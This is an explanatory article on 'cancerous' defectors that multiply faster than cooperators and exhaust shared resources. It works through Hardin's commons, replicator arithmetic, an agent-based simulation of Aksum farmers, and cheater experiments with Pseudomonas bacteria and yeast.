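# Cancerous agents: how fast-multiplying defectors exhaust shared resources, and what stops them

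## What a fast-multiplying defector is, and the basic argument for collapse

When a population depends on a shared resource, a member that uses the resource without contributing to it can often leave more successors than its neighbours do. Its successors behave the same way. If they become common enough, the resource may fail, and the population may fail with it. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied versions of this problem. Some populations die out, some shrink, and many carry on with a few freeloaders among them.

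The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* is an example. When its food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather and build a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into spores, a dormant form that can survive starvation. The rest die or stay as ordinary rod-shaped cells. Some mutant strains make few spores when they live alone but more than their share when mixed with a normal strain. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024), such strains have repeatedly increased fast in laboratory populations, and some of those populations then crashed or went extinct.

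### Cooperators, defectors and "social cancer"

A cooperator contributes to a shared resource, or limits what it takes from it, to its own disadvantage. A defector uses the resource without doing either. Biologists usually call it a cheater, and economists a free-rider. None of these words implies intention, and a bacterium can be a defector because it lacks a working gene.

A cancerous agent is a defector whose lineage multiplies faster than its neighbours do while living on what they produce or preserve. This excludes a free-rider that leaves no more successors than anyone else, because the burden it imposes doesn't grow. It also excludes a strain that multiplies faster by living on a food nobody else was eating, because it takes nothing from the others.

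"Cancerous agent" is an analogy, not a standard term. The closest term in the literature is "social cancer". In *The Cape honeybee*, Oldroyd (2002) applied it to a line of worker bees that invades other bees' colonies and lays eggs there for the hosts to raise. In *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025) use it for colony members whose uncontrolled reproduction harms the colony. They look for the same pattern at other scales, from stretches of DNA that copy themselves inside a cell to whole species that overbreed.

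The comparison with a tumour, whose cells multiply at the expense of the body around them, is limited because bodies have evolved elaborate defences against runaway cells. Natural selection has acted on bodies since multicellular life began, but a herd on a pasture has no such history of being selected as a unit. Laplane and colleagues think it unclear whether selection among whole populations has ever been strong enough to stop organisms from breeding until they wreck their surroundings.

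A trait can multiply through copying or imitation as well as reproduction. A cell divides, a computer program writes a copy of itself into memory, and a farmer takes up a neighbour's methods because the neighbour seems to be doing well. In each case more members carry the trait, so the same arithmetic applies, with a "generation" meaning one round of replacement. But when a habit spreads by imitation, cooperators can disappear without anybody dying, and they can reappear as quickly as people change their minds.

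### Taking too much and supplying too little

Defectors can ruin a shared resource in two ways, depending on where the resource comes from.

*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) defines a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, as one where whatever one user takes is lost to the others and keeping users out is prohibitively expensive. Because the fish are there before anyone cooperates, users cooperate by limiting their catch, and defectors do damage by taking too much.

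A public good exists only because some members of a group use their own resources to produce it, and others can then benefit without contributing. Yeast cells, for example, make invertase, an enzyme that helps break down table sugar, and a cell that makes none can still feed on the result. A defector of this kind does damage by failing to produce the good, so it can be ruinous even if it eats no more than its neighbours. This also affects recovery. An overfished stock may regrow by itself once fishing eases, if it has not sunk too low, but a public good comes back only if some producers remain.

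Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, treat both as versions of one problem, although they note that some researchers would reserve the name for resources that exist independently of their users. They also include wasteful competition. A plant that outgrows its neighbours gets more light, so its neighbours must grow taller too, and all of them put resources into stems that could have gone into seeds. The plants lose the benefit of all staying short, even though the light has not been used up.

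Both kinds of ruin bear on carrying capacity, the population size that an environment can support. In the usual model of growth, called logistic, a population of size B grows at the rate

rB(1 − B/K)

where r is its growth rate when it is small and K is the carrying capacity. Growth is nearly exponential at first, slows as B rises, and stops when B reaches K. The formula makes K look like a fixed property of the place, but it often depends on what the members do. Yeast that make invertase can live on sugar that would feed far fewer cells without it. And overshooting K can lower it. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, an encyclopedia entry, describes herds that outgrew their land: the soil compacted and eroded, weeds that cattle could not eat replaced the good plants, and many animals and people died.

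### Hardin's two arguments

The best-known argument that shared resources end in ruin appears in ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, but the damage from the extra grazing is spread across all N herders, so he bears only 1/N of it. Suppose there are twenty herders, and one more animal earns its owner 1 and does 3 worth of damage to the pasture. The owner's share of the damage is 0.15, so he gains 0.85, while the group as a whole loses 2. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all keep adding animals, and Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

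This argument assumes that people weigh costs and benefits, which bacteria do not do. But the essay was mainly about human population growth, and for that Hardin used a second argument that does not need this assumption. He credited it to Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist. If a society appeals to its members to have fewer children, some will respond more than others. Those who ignore the appeal will have more children, and if the children take after their parents, fewer people in the next generation will respond to such an appeal. Over enough generations, restraint disappears.

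Hardin went on to argue for coercive limits on family size, which critics have attacked. He also imagined a pasture with no rules, whereas the political economist Elinor Ostrom later documented many communities that govern shared resources themselves. His argument about reproduction can be judged separately from these two issues. Hardin himself noted that it fails among birds, where parents that breed too freely raise fewer young because they cannot feed them all. The harm from overbreeding falls on the parents responsible, so restraint benefits them.

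### How fast defectors spread

The reproductive argument has a simple mathematical form. Take a population with C cooperators and D defectors. Each cooperator leaves k successors on average, and each defector leaves w times as many, or wk. The next generation then has kC cooperators and wkD defectors. Divide one by the other and k cancels:

new odds = w × old odds

where the odds are the number of defectors per cooperator, D/C. If w stays the same, then after t generations

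odds after t generations = wᵗ × starting odds

The University of British Columbia's *Models of Selection*, a set of lecture notes, has the same rule for two variants of a gene. Another of the university's lectures, the University of British Columbia's *Selection Part 1*, works with shares instead of odds. If defectors make up a share p of the population, their share in the next generation is

p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

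The denominator is the population's average success, counting a cooperator's success as 1. So the defectors' share grows whenever they do better than average, which they always do if w is above 1 and any cooperators remain. The formula is the generation-by-generation form of the replicator dynamics, equations in which any strategy that does better than average gains share.

Now start with one defector in a population of 1,000 and give defectors a 10% advantage, so that w = 1.1. The starting odds are 1 to 999. Defectors reach half the population when the odds reach 1, that is, when 1.1ᵗ = 999. Taking logarithms, t = ln 999 / ln 1.1, or about 72 generations. Their progress along the way is uneven:

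| Generation | Defectors' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 24 | 1% |
| 48 | 9% |
| 72 | 49% |
| 96 | 90% |

For the first third of that time, an observer would barely notice the defectors. Nick Barton (2016), in lecture notes on population genetics, gives a more extreme case, in which the favoured type has an advantage of about 1% and starts at one in 100,000. It needs about 930 generations to reach a tenth of the population, but only about 440 more to reach nine tenths. Starting rarer delays defectors only slightly, because their odds grow geometrically. In the 10% example, a defector ten times rarer would reach half the population just 24 generations later.

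### Why a takeover need not be a collapse

Whether the population survives depends on k, which cancelled out of the odds. Suppose cooperators leave 2 successors each and defectors leave 2.2, or cooperators leave 0.9 and defectors 0.99. In both cases w is 1.1, and defectors reach half the population on the same schedule. But the population more than doubles every generation in the first case and dies out in the second.

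A takeover by defectors leads to collapse only if k falls far enough as they become common. In a simple example, each member would leave 0.8 successors unaided. A public good adds up to 0.6, in proportion to the share of cooperators, and producing it reduces each cooperator's successors by 0.1. A population made up only of cooperators leaves 1.3 successors per member and grows. In any mix, a defector leaves 0.1 more successors than a cooperator, so defectors spread. Once they exceed 60% of the population, the average drops below 1 and the population starts to shrink. When only defectors are left, it loses a fifth of its members every generation until it dies out.

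If the 0.8 were 1.05 instead, defectors would still take over and the public good would still disappear completely. But each member would then leave 1.05 successors, so the population would survive and keep growing, though more slowly than before.

Rankin and colleagues use the term "collapsing tragedy" for cases where selfish behaviour destroys the whole resource. This kills the population only if the resource was essential, so the population that ends at 1.05 has survived a collapsing tragedy. In a "component tragedy", competition stops before the resource is gone, but the members are worse off than they might have been. The overgrown plants, for example, produce less than short ones would but are in no danger of dying out as a result. Rankin and colleagues suggest measuring how bad a tragedy is by how far the group falls short of what it would achieve if all its members had the same interests.

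Their survey of the biological literature lists twelve kinds of component tragedy and two of collapse, and one of those two is a theoretical prediction about fish. These counts are a poor guide to the true ratio, because populations that have destroyed themselves are hard to study, and the species that survive to be studied presumably have defences against the most common kinds of cheating.

### Five conditions for collapse

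The argument that defectors will destroy a population they invade can be written as five conditions.

1. Successors carry the trait, whether they get it by inheritance, copying or imitation.
2. Defectors leave more successors than cooperators do, and still do so when they are common.
3. Cooperators and defectors draw equally on the resource, so that cooperators keep no extra share of what they produce or save.
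4. The population cannot live on what remains once cooperators are rare.
5. Nothing removes defectors, stops them from multiplying or confines them to groups of their own.

If all five conditions hold, collapse follows. Collapse can also have other causes. A drought can kill a population of perfect cooperators, and a population of identical members can overgraze its land without any defector spreading. But when a population survives despite many opportunities for cheating, at least one of the five conditions must not hold, so checking each of them can help explain why it survived.

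Sometimes defecting brings no benefit. A meerkat that stands guard may be safer because it is keeping watch, in which case it would gain nothing by shirking. Social amoebae are single cells that gather into a stalk topped with spores. Certain cheating mutants among them cannot spread because the mutation that makes them cheat also prevents them from forming spores. More of a resource can also be worth little to an individual that already has enough. A vampire bat that has just fed has much less use for a meal of blood than a hungry one, so it gains little by refusing to share.

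Members do not have equal access to the shared resource when they live mostly among their relatives. The benefits a cooperator creates then go largely to other cooperators, and defectors in a group have mainly each other to exploit. Biologists call this mechanism kin selection, and Rankin and colleagues expect it to matter wherever populations divide into groups or spread out in space.

The argument for collapse requires that the population cannot live on what remains, even when it is sparse. As numbers fall, each survivor may have more to eat and fewer rivals to fight, and defecting can become less advantageous. Some bacteria, for example, make less of the toxins they use against rival strains when few other cells are around. Such feedback can stop a decline before the population reaches zero.

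Finally, members may act against defectors directly. Honeybee workers eat the eggs that other workers lay, at almost no loss to themselves. Punishment that harms the punisher is harder to explain, because a member that cooperates but leaves the punishing to others, called a second-order free-rider, does better than one that does both. Such punishment is itself a public good, so free-riding can undermine it too.

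## Simulated farmers at Aksum: defectors end a boom

Defectors took over a simulated population of farmers at Aksum without wiping it out. Aksum, a city in the highlands of northern Ethiopia, became the centre of a trading kingdom in the first millennium CE. Its inscriptions rarely mention any administration, and its first leaders may have had religious authority without the power to make people obey, although historians have traditionally described early Aksum as a centralised state. Vasellini, Ferrandino and colleagues built the simulation to see whether farmers could have kept up a shared effort without leaders who could make them obey (*Cooperative behavior in pre-state societies*, 2025).

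Simulated farmers who cooperated enriched the soil, and the population boomed. Then defectors spread, the soil lost its added fertility, and the population settled at the size it reached in runs where nobody could improve the soil.

### The rules of the simulation

The simulation is an agent-based model, a program that gives each individual a few rules and tracks what every individual does step by step. It extends Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which agents roam a grid gathering a food called sugar. The map uses survey data on soil, rivers and 698 archaeological sites around Aksum.

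In each round, or tick, an agent looks up to five patches away, moves towards rich and uncrowded land, gathers sugar and eats 2 units. It dies when its sugar runs out or when it reaches an age limit between 40 and 60 ticks. An agent that has stored 4 units can reproduce, at most twice in its life, and it gives half its sugar to the offspring. Every agent is either a cooperator or a defector, and offspring have a 95% chance of inheriting their parent's type.

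Near the ancient sites, agents play a public goods game with everyone within three patches of the centre. Each cooperator donates 10% of its sugar and defectors donate nothing. The game succeeds if the donations reach

T = 0.05N + 0.05R

where N is the number of participants and R is all the sugar they hold. Success pays nobody directly. Instead, every patch in the area can now hold 1.5 more units of sugar, which feeds whoever happens to be standing there, defectors included.

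The formula for T implies that a game needs a majority of cooperators. Suppose each participant holds s units of sugar and a share c of them cooperate. Donations come to 0.1csN, and the threshold is 0.05N + 0.05sN, so the game succeeds when

c ≥ 0.5 + 0.5/s

The share of agents that must cooperate rises from 55% when each holds 10 units of sugar to 62.5% when each holds 4. Crowding therefore makes success harder, because it leaves each agent with less sugar.

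The gains also fade. A patch above its natural fertility loses 0.7 units of capacity per tick, but never drops below its natural level. Ten successes in a row add 8.7 units, all of which are lost after thirteen ticks without a success.

### What happened in the runs

Vasellini and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with the game and 100 times without it. The average population peaked at around 3,200 agents with the game and 2,400 without it, but ended at about 2,100 in both cases. The difference in population was statistically significant early on and disappeared later.

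Successful games became more frequent until about tick 80, and cooperators clustered around some of the sites. Between ticks 100 and 300, defectors moved into those areas and most games began to fail. By the end there were about 850 cooperators and 1,300 defectors.

The defectors did not cause all of the fall from 3,200. The population without the game also dropped, from 2,400 to 2,100, because it had outgrown its food supply. Mutation can also make cooperation fail. If one agent in twenty switches type at birth and neither type has an advantage, the population drifts towards half cooperators and half defectors, which leaves too few cooperators for a typical game to succeed. So the simulation alone does not show how much of the bust came from the defectors' advantage.

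Changing one setting at a time made little difference to the final population, except when that setting was appetite. When cooperators gave 50% of their sugar, the peak rose, but the final population stayed within about 5% of 2,100. When added fertility faded at 0.5 per tick instead of 0.7, the population peaked at about 4,000 and then returned to the same level. But when agents needed 3 or 4 units of sugar per tick, the population crashed to fewer than 500 and never recovered. Cooperators and defectors had the same appetite, so this crash came from how much everyone ate.

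### Three equations for the same boom

Vasellini, Cecconi and Vilone (2026), in *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons*, reduced the simulation to three equations. These contain no mutation, so any decline in cooperation must come from the defectors' faster growth. With A for the number of cooperators, B for the number of defectors and N for the two together, the equations are

Aₜ₊₁ = max(0, r_A Aₜ (1 − Nₜ/Kₜ))

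Bₜ₊₁ = max(0, r_B Bₜ (1 − Nₜ/Kₜ))

Kₜ₊₁ = max(K_min, Kₜ − δ + ΔSₜ)

The first two equations have the same form. Each cooperator would leave r_A successors on empty land, and each defector r_B. Maintaining the soil leaves cooperators with fewer successors, so r_A is smaller. The term (1 − N/K) represents crowding, which reduces everyone's successors by the same proportion. K is the carrying capacity, but in these equations nobody leaves any successors when N equals K, so the population settles below K. The "max" only prevents negative populations.

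The third equation describes the land's capacity, which falls by δ every step through erosion and neglect. It also gains Δ if cooperators make up at least half the population (Sₜ = 1), and nothing otherwise (Sₜ = 0). Capacity never falls below K_min, the level that the land supports without help.

The published example sets K_min at 1 and measures everything else against it. It starts with 0.020 cooperators and 0.000318 defectors, or about 63 cooperators per defector. The growth rates are 2.860 and 2.995. By the odds rule for two competing types, the number of cooperators per defector shrinks each step by a factor of 2.860/2.995, or 0.955. Cooperators lose their majority when

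63 × 0.955ᵗ = 1

which gives t = ln 63 / −ln 0.955, or about 90 steps. Until then the land gains 0.00483 and loses 0.0015 per step, so capacity rises by 0.00333 each time and reaches 1.30. After that it only loses, and it needs another 200 steps to get back to 1.

| Step | Cooperators per defector | Cooperators' share | Capacity K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 98% | 1.00 |
| 30 | 16 | 94% | 1.10 |
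| 60 | 4 | 80% | 1.20 |
| 90 | 1 | 50% | 1.30 |
| 180 | 0.016 | 1.5% | 1.16 |
| 290 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1.00 |

After the first few steps the population stays at roughly two thirds of capacity, so it rises and falls with the land. Its peak is 1.29 times as high as it would be without the game. Cooperators are responsible for the boom, but their numbers start to fall after about 33 steps, while the total population keeps growing until about step 90.

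Each of these steps is a whole generation, but a simulated agent needs many ticks to gather enough sugar to reproduce, so a step does not correspond to a tick. Vasellini and colleagues did not fit the equations to the simulation, and they compare only the shapes of the two curves.

### Why the population returns to the same level

Once the cooperators have gone and the land is back at K_min, the population stops changing when each defector leaves exactly one successor:

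r_B (1 − B/K_min) = 1

Rearranging gives the final level:

B = K_min (1 − 1/r_B)

With r_B at 2.995, this is 0.666. The formula includes the land's natural capacity and the defectors' growth rate, but not the bonus from cooperation, the rate at which the land decays or the initial number of cooperators, so nothing the cooperators built affects the final population. Cooperators also cannot recover at this level, because each leaves only 0.955 successors while each defector leaves one.

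Richer land would not prolong the boom, because it helps cooperators and defectors equally. Land affects growth through the crowding term, which is the same in both equations and so cancels out of the ratio of cooperators to defectors. If the bonus Δ were twice as large, capacity would climb to 1.73 instead of 1.30, but the boom would still stop after 90 steps. A smaller growth penalty for cooperating would prolong it. If r_A were 99% of r_B instead of 95.5%, cooperators would keep their majority for about 410 steps.

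This result depends on everyone having the same access to the improved land. In the simulation, however, the improved patches lie near clusters of cooperators, and the peak comes later when cooperators donate more. The equations do not reproduce this delay.

### What the equations leave out

The equations have no space. Everybody plays one game together, so cooperators can't gather in places where they mostly benefit one another.

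Leaving out mutation explains why cooperators vanish from the equations but still make up about 40% of the simulated population. In the simulation, new cooperators keep appearing by mutation, and away from the game areas they pay no cost, because they have nothing to donate to. Adding the 5% mutation rate to the equations has a similar effect. If c is the cooperators' share, it stops changing when

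c(0.955c + 1 − c) = 0.95 × 0.955c + 0.05(1 − c)

The solution is c = 0.40. The close match is partly luck, since the growth rates were only illustrative. But it means a large minority of cooperators can survive even when cooperation isn't working. At 40%, they fall short of the majority needed for the land to get a bonus.

Neither model includes punishment or any other response to defectors. Vasellini and colleagues conclude that large, complex societies probably need a central authority to sustain cooperation. The simulation supports a narrower claim, that cooperation fails among agents who cannot respond to defectors. It tests neither an authority nor alternatives such as neighbours who punish one another or exclude defectors from the improved land. In the equations, a penalty that cut the defectors' growth rate by just 5% would bring it down to 2.845, below the cooperators' 2.860, and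 the cooperators would start to gain. The equations don't specify who would impose the penalty or what burden that would place on them.

Both models also assume that the land cannot fall below its natural fertility, so it can always support some people, and losing the public good cannot cause extinction. If K_min were 0 in the published example, capacity would keep falling after the cooperators lost their majority, and the population would die out about 870 steps later. Overworked soil can end up less fertile than it began, so the simulated farmers' survival is not evidence that real farmers would survive.

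### Crashes that defectors do not cause

The equations can also produce crashes not caused by defection. They update the population one generation at a time, so it can overshoot its food supply before the shortage has any effect. When the growth rate is below 3, the population settles at a steady level. Above 3 it swings between a high and a low level, and above about 3.57 it fluctuates irregularly.

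If the growth rate is above 4, the population can wipe itself out. Take a growth rate of 4.2, a capacity of 1 and a population of 0.5. The next generation is 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.05, which is more than the capacity. The crowding term then turns negative, the "max" replaces the result with zero, and everyone is dead. The population also crashes if it starts out larger than the capacity. Both crashes would happen even if everyone cooperated. Another common formula, the Ricker model, avoids them because overcrowding can shrink the population drastically but never to zero.

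Simulated populations can also crash without defectors. In *Agentization of Two Population-Driven Models of Mathematical Biology*, Stevenson (2021) ran a Sugarscape-type model in which all the agents were identical. Depending on how readily they bred, the population held steady, rose and fell in cycles, or fluctuated chaotically. Waves of agents sometimes ate everything in their path and then starved, unable to see or reach the food further away. If a few stragglers survived behind the wave, the population recovered. Otherwise it went extinct, even with plenty of food left elsewhere on the map.

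The ups and downs in the Aksum runs appear with and without the game, so they are not a sign of defection. The evidence about cooperation is that the boom is higher when agents play the game and later loses that extra height.

Defectors can still make a population less steady if they raise its growth rate above 3. For example, if cooperators have a growth rate of 2.95 and defectors 3.09, the population settles while cooperators are the majority. Once defectors have taken over, it swings between about 0.56 and 0.76 of capacity.

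### The real Aksum

Archaeologists disagree about whether anything like this happened at Aksum. Butzer (1981), in *Rise and Fall of Axum, Ethiopia*, argued that heavy land use and less reliable rain ruined the soil in the seventh and eighth centuries, after trade had already declined, and that people had largely abandoned the city by 800. But Ruiz-Giralt, Bouchaud and colleagues (2021), in *Human-woodland interactions during the Pre-Aksumite and Aksumite periods in northeastern Tigray, Ethiopia*, examined 2,708 pieces of charcoal from two sites in the region and found no major or abrupt environmental change. People had degraded the landscape there in the first half of the first millennium BCE, but it recovered gradually over some 1,500 years, which included the kingdom's rise and most of its history.

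Other historians blame the loss of the Red Sea trade and political fragmentation. Vasellini and colleagues do not say which explanation is right. Their equations predict that if failing cooperation caused the decline, the land would affect the boom's height but not its length, and archaeologists could look for that pattern.

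## Bacteria and yeast: one population dies out, the other becomes fragile

The simulated farmers at Aksum could always fall back on the natural fertility of their land, but bacteria that live on gelatin have no such reserve. They cannot absorb gelatin until an enzyme has cut it into small pieces, so if no cell releases the enzyme, they all starve. In one experiment, defectors that did not release the enzyme drove most of the populations they entered down to undetectable numbers. Yeast that live on table sugar face a similar problem. Defectors came to make up more than 90% of a yeast population without making it noticeably smaller, but the population lost much of its ability to recover from a shock.

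### Bacteria in a flowing vessel

In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases protein-cutting enzymes called proteases. It switches them on by quorum sensing. Each cell releases a signal molecule, and when the cells are crowded enough for the molecule to build up, a protein called LasR turns on the protease genes. The defectors are mutants that lack the *lasR* gene, so they do not respond to the signal and make almost no protease. They hardly grew on their own in gelatin, but their share of a mixed culture rose from 1% to 4.3% within 36 hours.

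Lynn and colleagues grew the bacteria in a chemostat, a stirred vessel where fresh food flows in constantly and the contents, including cells, flow out at the same rate. The vessel held 100 millilitres and received 12 millilitres an hour, so about 12% of the contents left every hour. A population had to double every 5.8 hours to keep its numbers steady.

The outflow matters because it removes cells. In a closed flask, defectors can stop growth, but the existing cells remain. Many experiments with microbes use closed flasks or plates, which is one reason so few have recorded a complete collapse.

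### Why the cooperators' share can only fall

Write C for the density of cooperators and D for the density of defectors. F is the growth rate of a cell that puts all its food into growth. It depends on how much digested food is in the vessel and is the same for every cell. Cooperators spend a share q of their food on making the enzyme, and v is the share of the vessel's contents that flows out each hour. The two populations then change at the rates

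dC/dt = C[(1 − q)F − v]

dD/dt = D[F − v]

Each bracket is growth minus washout. The number of cooperators per defector, C/D, changes at a rate equal to the difference between the brackets:

(1 − q)F − v − (F − v) = −qF

The outflow removes both types in the same proportion, so it cancels. The remaining expression is negative whenever the cells have any food to grow on, so the cooperators' share falls. Richer food or a slower flow can change how fast the share falls, through F, but neither can reverse the decline.

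Cooperators die out here, although the Aksum model showed that a falling share need not be fatal. The inflow carries limited food, so defectors cannot increase forever, and in the long run their growth rate F cannot average more than the outflow rate v. Cooperators grow at only (1 − q)F, where q is the fraction of growth lost to making the enzyme, so their growth averages at most (1 − q)v. Because they wash out at rate v, they decline at an average rate of at least qv. With an outflow of 12% an hour and a 20% loss of growth, cooperators would eventually shrink by at least 2.4% an hour, halving at least every 29 hours.

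Enzyme washes out, and too few cooperators remain to replace it. Digested food then runs low, F drops below v, and the defectors wash out too, leaving the vessel full of undigested food.

Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017) proved this mathematically in *Tragedy of the Commons in the Chemostat*. If any defectors are present at the start, cooperators, defectors, enzyme and digested food all decline towards zero. The proof needs only mild assumptions about the chemistry, namely that digestion stops without the enzyme or the raw food, and that growth stops without digested food. The flow and the food supply may vary, as long as each stays between fixed positive limits. The result also holds if digestion takes several chemical steps.

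The assumptions about the cells are more restrictive. Cooperators and defectors must take up food equally fast and turn it into new cells equally well, so that the only difference between them is the burden of making the enzyme. Defecting must have no harmful side effects. The vessel must also be thoroughly mixed, so that cooperators have no better access than defectors to the food they digest, and there are no separate groups, which can rescue cooperators in other settings.

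The theorem puts no limit on how long the predicted outcome could take. It also treats cell numbers as continuous quantities, which leaves out the possibility that a lone mutant in a real vessel washes out by chance before it can multiply.

Cooperators can die out even in a vessel without defectors. Under some conditions they always wash out, because they cannot make enough enzyme to keep pace with the flow. Under others they reach a steady population if they start with enough cells and enzyme, and otherwise die out. In two simulations with the same settings, Schuster and colleagues found that a population of cooperators persisted on its own but died out when they added a few defectors.

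### What happened in the vessel

Lynn and colleagues measured the bacteria by optical density, which rises as more cells cloud the liquid. In two cultures of cooperators alone, density dropped when the flow began, then held near 0.30 for the rest of the eight days. By the end, 3% of the cells in one culture and 5% in the other had lost the ability to make protease. If the theorem applies to these cultures, they too would eventually have collapsed.

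Four other cultures began with 10% *lasR* mutants. They grew for about two days without flow, and their density declined steadily after the flow began. Three fell below the limit of detection, and the fourth ended at a density of about 0.05. A culture near the detection limit still contains about 100 million cells, so the experiment showed a collapse but not complete extinction.

In the three cultures that fell below detection, the defectors' share rose to about 80% and then levelled off. Quorum sensing explains why it stopped short of 100%. When cooperators become sparse, the signal fades, and they stop making the enzyme and paying for it. Lynn and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed cost q with one that depends on the density of cooperators:

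Q(C) = qC² / (C² + K²)

Here K is the density at which the share of food energy a cooperator spends on the enzyme reaches half its maximum. The version that best matched the data had q at 0.61 and K at an optical density of 0.094. A cooperator in a culture at 0.30 would then spend about 56% of its food energy on the enzyme. At a density of 0.094 it would spend about 30%, and at a third of that density only 6%. When cooperators spend so little on the enzyme, the two types grow at nearly the same rate and their proportions stop changing. But the vessel is still losing enzyme, so the population keeps dying even though the cooperators' share of it holds steady.

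These values are estimates from a fitted model, and 0.61 is close to the top of the range that Lynn and colleagues had considered plausible, about 0.04 to 0.63. The model also suggests that the bacteria would still have died out if cooperators had devoted less to making the enzyme. Cooperators needed a q of at least about 0.25 to make enough enzyme to survive even by themselves, and a higher q gives defectors a larger advantage.

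Some researchers have proposed treating infections by introducing bacteria that exploit the ones causing the disease. Because this depends on outflow, Lynn and colleagues expect it to work best where fluid keeps moving, as in the urinary tract, while a wound would need regular washing. The same process would be a problem in wastewater treatment, which relies on microbes to digest waste. Schuster and colleagues point out that even a few defectors could eventually leave the waste undigested.

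### Mutations that changed the defectors' course

The fitted equations matched the decline in total density well, but they predicted a smaller share of defectors than the 80% in those three cultures. Lynn and colleagues suspected that faster-growing defectors had evolved during the experiment. To check, they took three defectors from the final population of each of those cultures and grew each one with normal cooperators. Eight of the nine did significantly better than the original *lasR* mutant.

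The original mutants carried an antibiotic-resistance gene that the cooperators lacked, which helped to trace where the fast defectors came from. In two of the cultures, the fast defectors were resistant, so they probably descended from the original mutants. In another, the defectors that displaced the mutants the researchers had added were not resistant, so they most likely descended from cooperators.

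Faster defectors can explain the high share, but they probably did not cause the collapse. Density began to fall as soon as the flow started, before new mutants could have become common, and simulations without mutation also collapsed.

In the culture that stayed at 0.05, defectors without the resistance gene also appeared, but they later dwindled, and the share of all defectors fell to a low level. Lynn and colleagues think a faster-growing cooperator may have evolved. They showed in a simulation that this could reduce the defectors' share, but they did not isolate or test such a cell.

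The growth equations indicate how much faster it would need to be. If a mutation multiplies a cooperator's growth by a, the cooperator outgrows an ordinary defector when

a(1 − q) > 1

If cooperating reduces growth by 20%, cooperators must raise their maximum growth rate by more than 25% to outgrow the original defectors. If it reduces growth by 61%, the fitted maximum, they must raise it by a factor of about 2.6. In the simulation of the unusual culture, the evolved cooperators had a maximum growth rate 2.9 times the original, enough to outgrow the original defectors even at the full reduction.

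Even after losing most of its defectors, the culture was too small to restore the public good, and it did not recover. Its density had dropped below the quorum-sensing threshold on the second day of flow and stayed there. Most of its cells could make protease, but at that density they made little of it, and the outflow kept the density low.

Other defences may have failed because of how the experiment was set up. *P. aeruginosa* makes cyanide and another toxin, pyocyanin, which have held back defectors in some closed-flask experiments, but a constant flow would dilute them. The defectors' high starting share, 10%, may also have left too little time for helpful mutations to arise among the cooperators, or overwhelmed defences that work only against rare defectors.

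### Yeast that kept their numbers

Yeast break down sucrose (table sugar) with invertase, an enzyme that sits just outside the cell membrane. The cell captures about 1% of the glucose and fructose this releases, and the rest drifts away and feeds other cells.

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, mixed normal yeast with a strain that lacked the invertase gene. They grew the mixtures in small wells of sucrose solution and moved 1/667 of each culture to fresh solution every day. A population had to multiply 667-fold each day, a little more than nine doublings, to keep its size. The two strains glowed in different colours, so a machine could count them separately.

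Populations of only cooperators settled at about 59,600 cells per microlitre at the end of each day. Mixed populations settled at about 57,800, of which only 8.6% were cooperators. The 3% difference is within the measurement error. Roughly 5,000 cooperators per microlitre were therefore supporting a population almost as large as one with twelve times as many cooperators.

It was therefore almost impossible to tell from population size that defectors had taken over. Sanchez and Gore then tested the two kinds of population under harsher conditions. In one test, they diluted the cultures 32,000-fold for a single day, then returned to the usual 667-fold. In others, they permanently raised the daily dilution to 1,739-fold, either at once or after ten days at 1,333-fold.

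| Test | Cooperators only: survived | Mixed: survived |
|---|---|---|
| One day at 32,000-fold | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Sudden lasting rise to 1,739-fold | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| The same rise in two steps | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The loss of cooperators accounts for much of the difference after the one-day shock. A 32,000-fold dilution of a pure population leaves roughly 370 cells in a well, all of which make invertase. The same dilution of a mixed population leaves about 360 cells, but only around 31 of them make invertase.

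Sanchez and Gore repeated the shock at ten strengths and found that the largest dilution mixed populations could survive was about a fifth as strong as the largest that pure cooperator populations could survive. If only the number of surviving cooperators mattered, the difference should have been about twelvefold. It may be smaller because cooperators grow faster than defectors when cells are sparse, which gives a mixed population some chance to rebuild its sugar supply.

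Each figure in the table comes from only six populations, but the contrast under the one-day shock is very large. Sanchez and Gore tested only dilution, but they expect that a temporary change in temperature, acidity or sugar would expose the same weakness.

### The line between recovery and extinction

To see why some populations recovered, Sanchez and Gore plotted each population's share of cooperators against its cell density and tracked how it moved on the graph from day to day. They followed 60 cultures from different starting points for five days, and another 60 that began near the stable mixture for eight days.

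A line on the graph, called a separatrix, separates populations dense enough to survive from those that die out. The line slants, so a population with few cooperators must be denser to survive than one with many. Even a population made up only of cooperators needs a minimum density, because a few scattered cells cannot release enough sugar for fast growth. The bacteria in the chemostat model have a similar threshold.

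Populations on the surviving side spiral towards the stable mixture. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (Allen and Nowak, 2013) explains the cycle behind this. When cooperators are scarce, sugar runs short and the population shrinks. Cooperators then do better than defectors because they keep a little of the sugar they produce, so their share rises. More cooperators release more sugar, and the population grows again. Once sugar is plentiful, defectors grow faster because they don't use resources to make invertase, and the cooperators' share falls. The swings shrink with each cycle until the population's density and the cooperators' share settle.

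Sanchez and Gore reproduced these paths with a simple model. Below a certain density of cooperators, both types grow slowly, but cooperators grow faster than defectors. Above that density, both types grow quickly, and defectors grow faster. Growth of both types also slows as the cells use up the nutrients in the well.

Populations on the other side of the line went extinct even as the share of cooperators in them rose. The cooperators multiplied faster than the defectors, but neither type could multiply 667-fold in a day. An observer who tracked only the cooperators' share would think the population was recovering.

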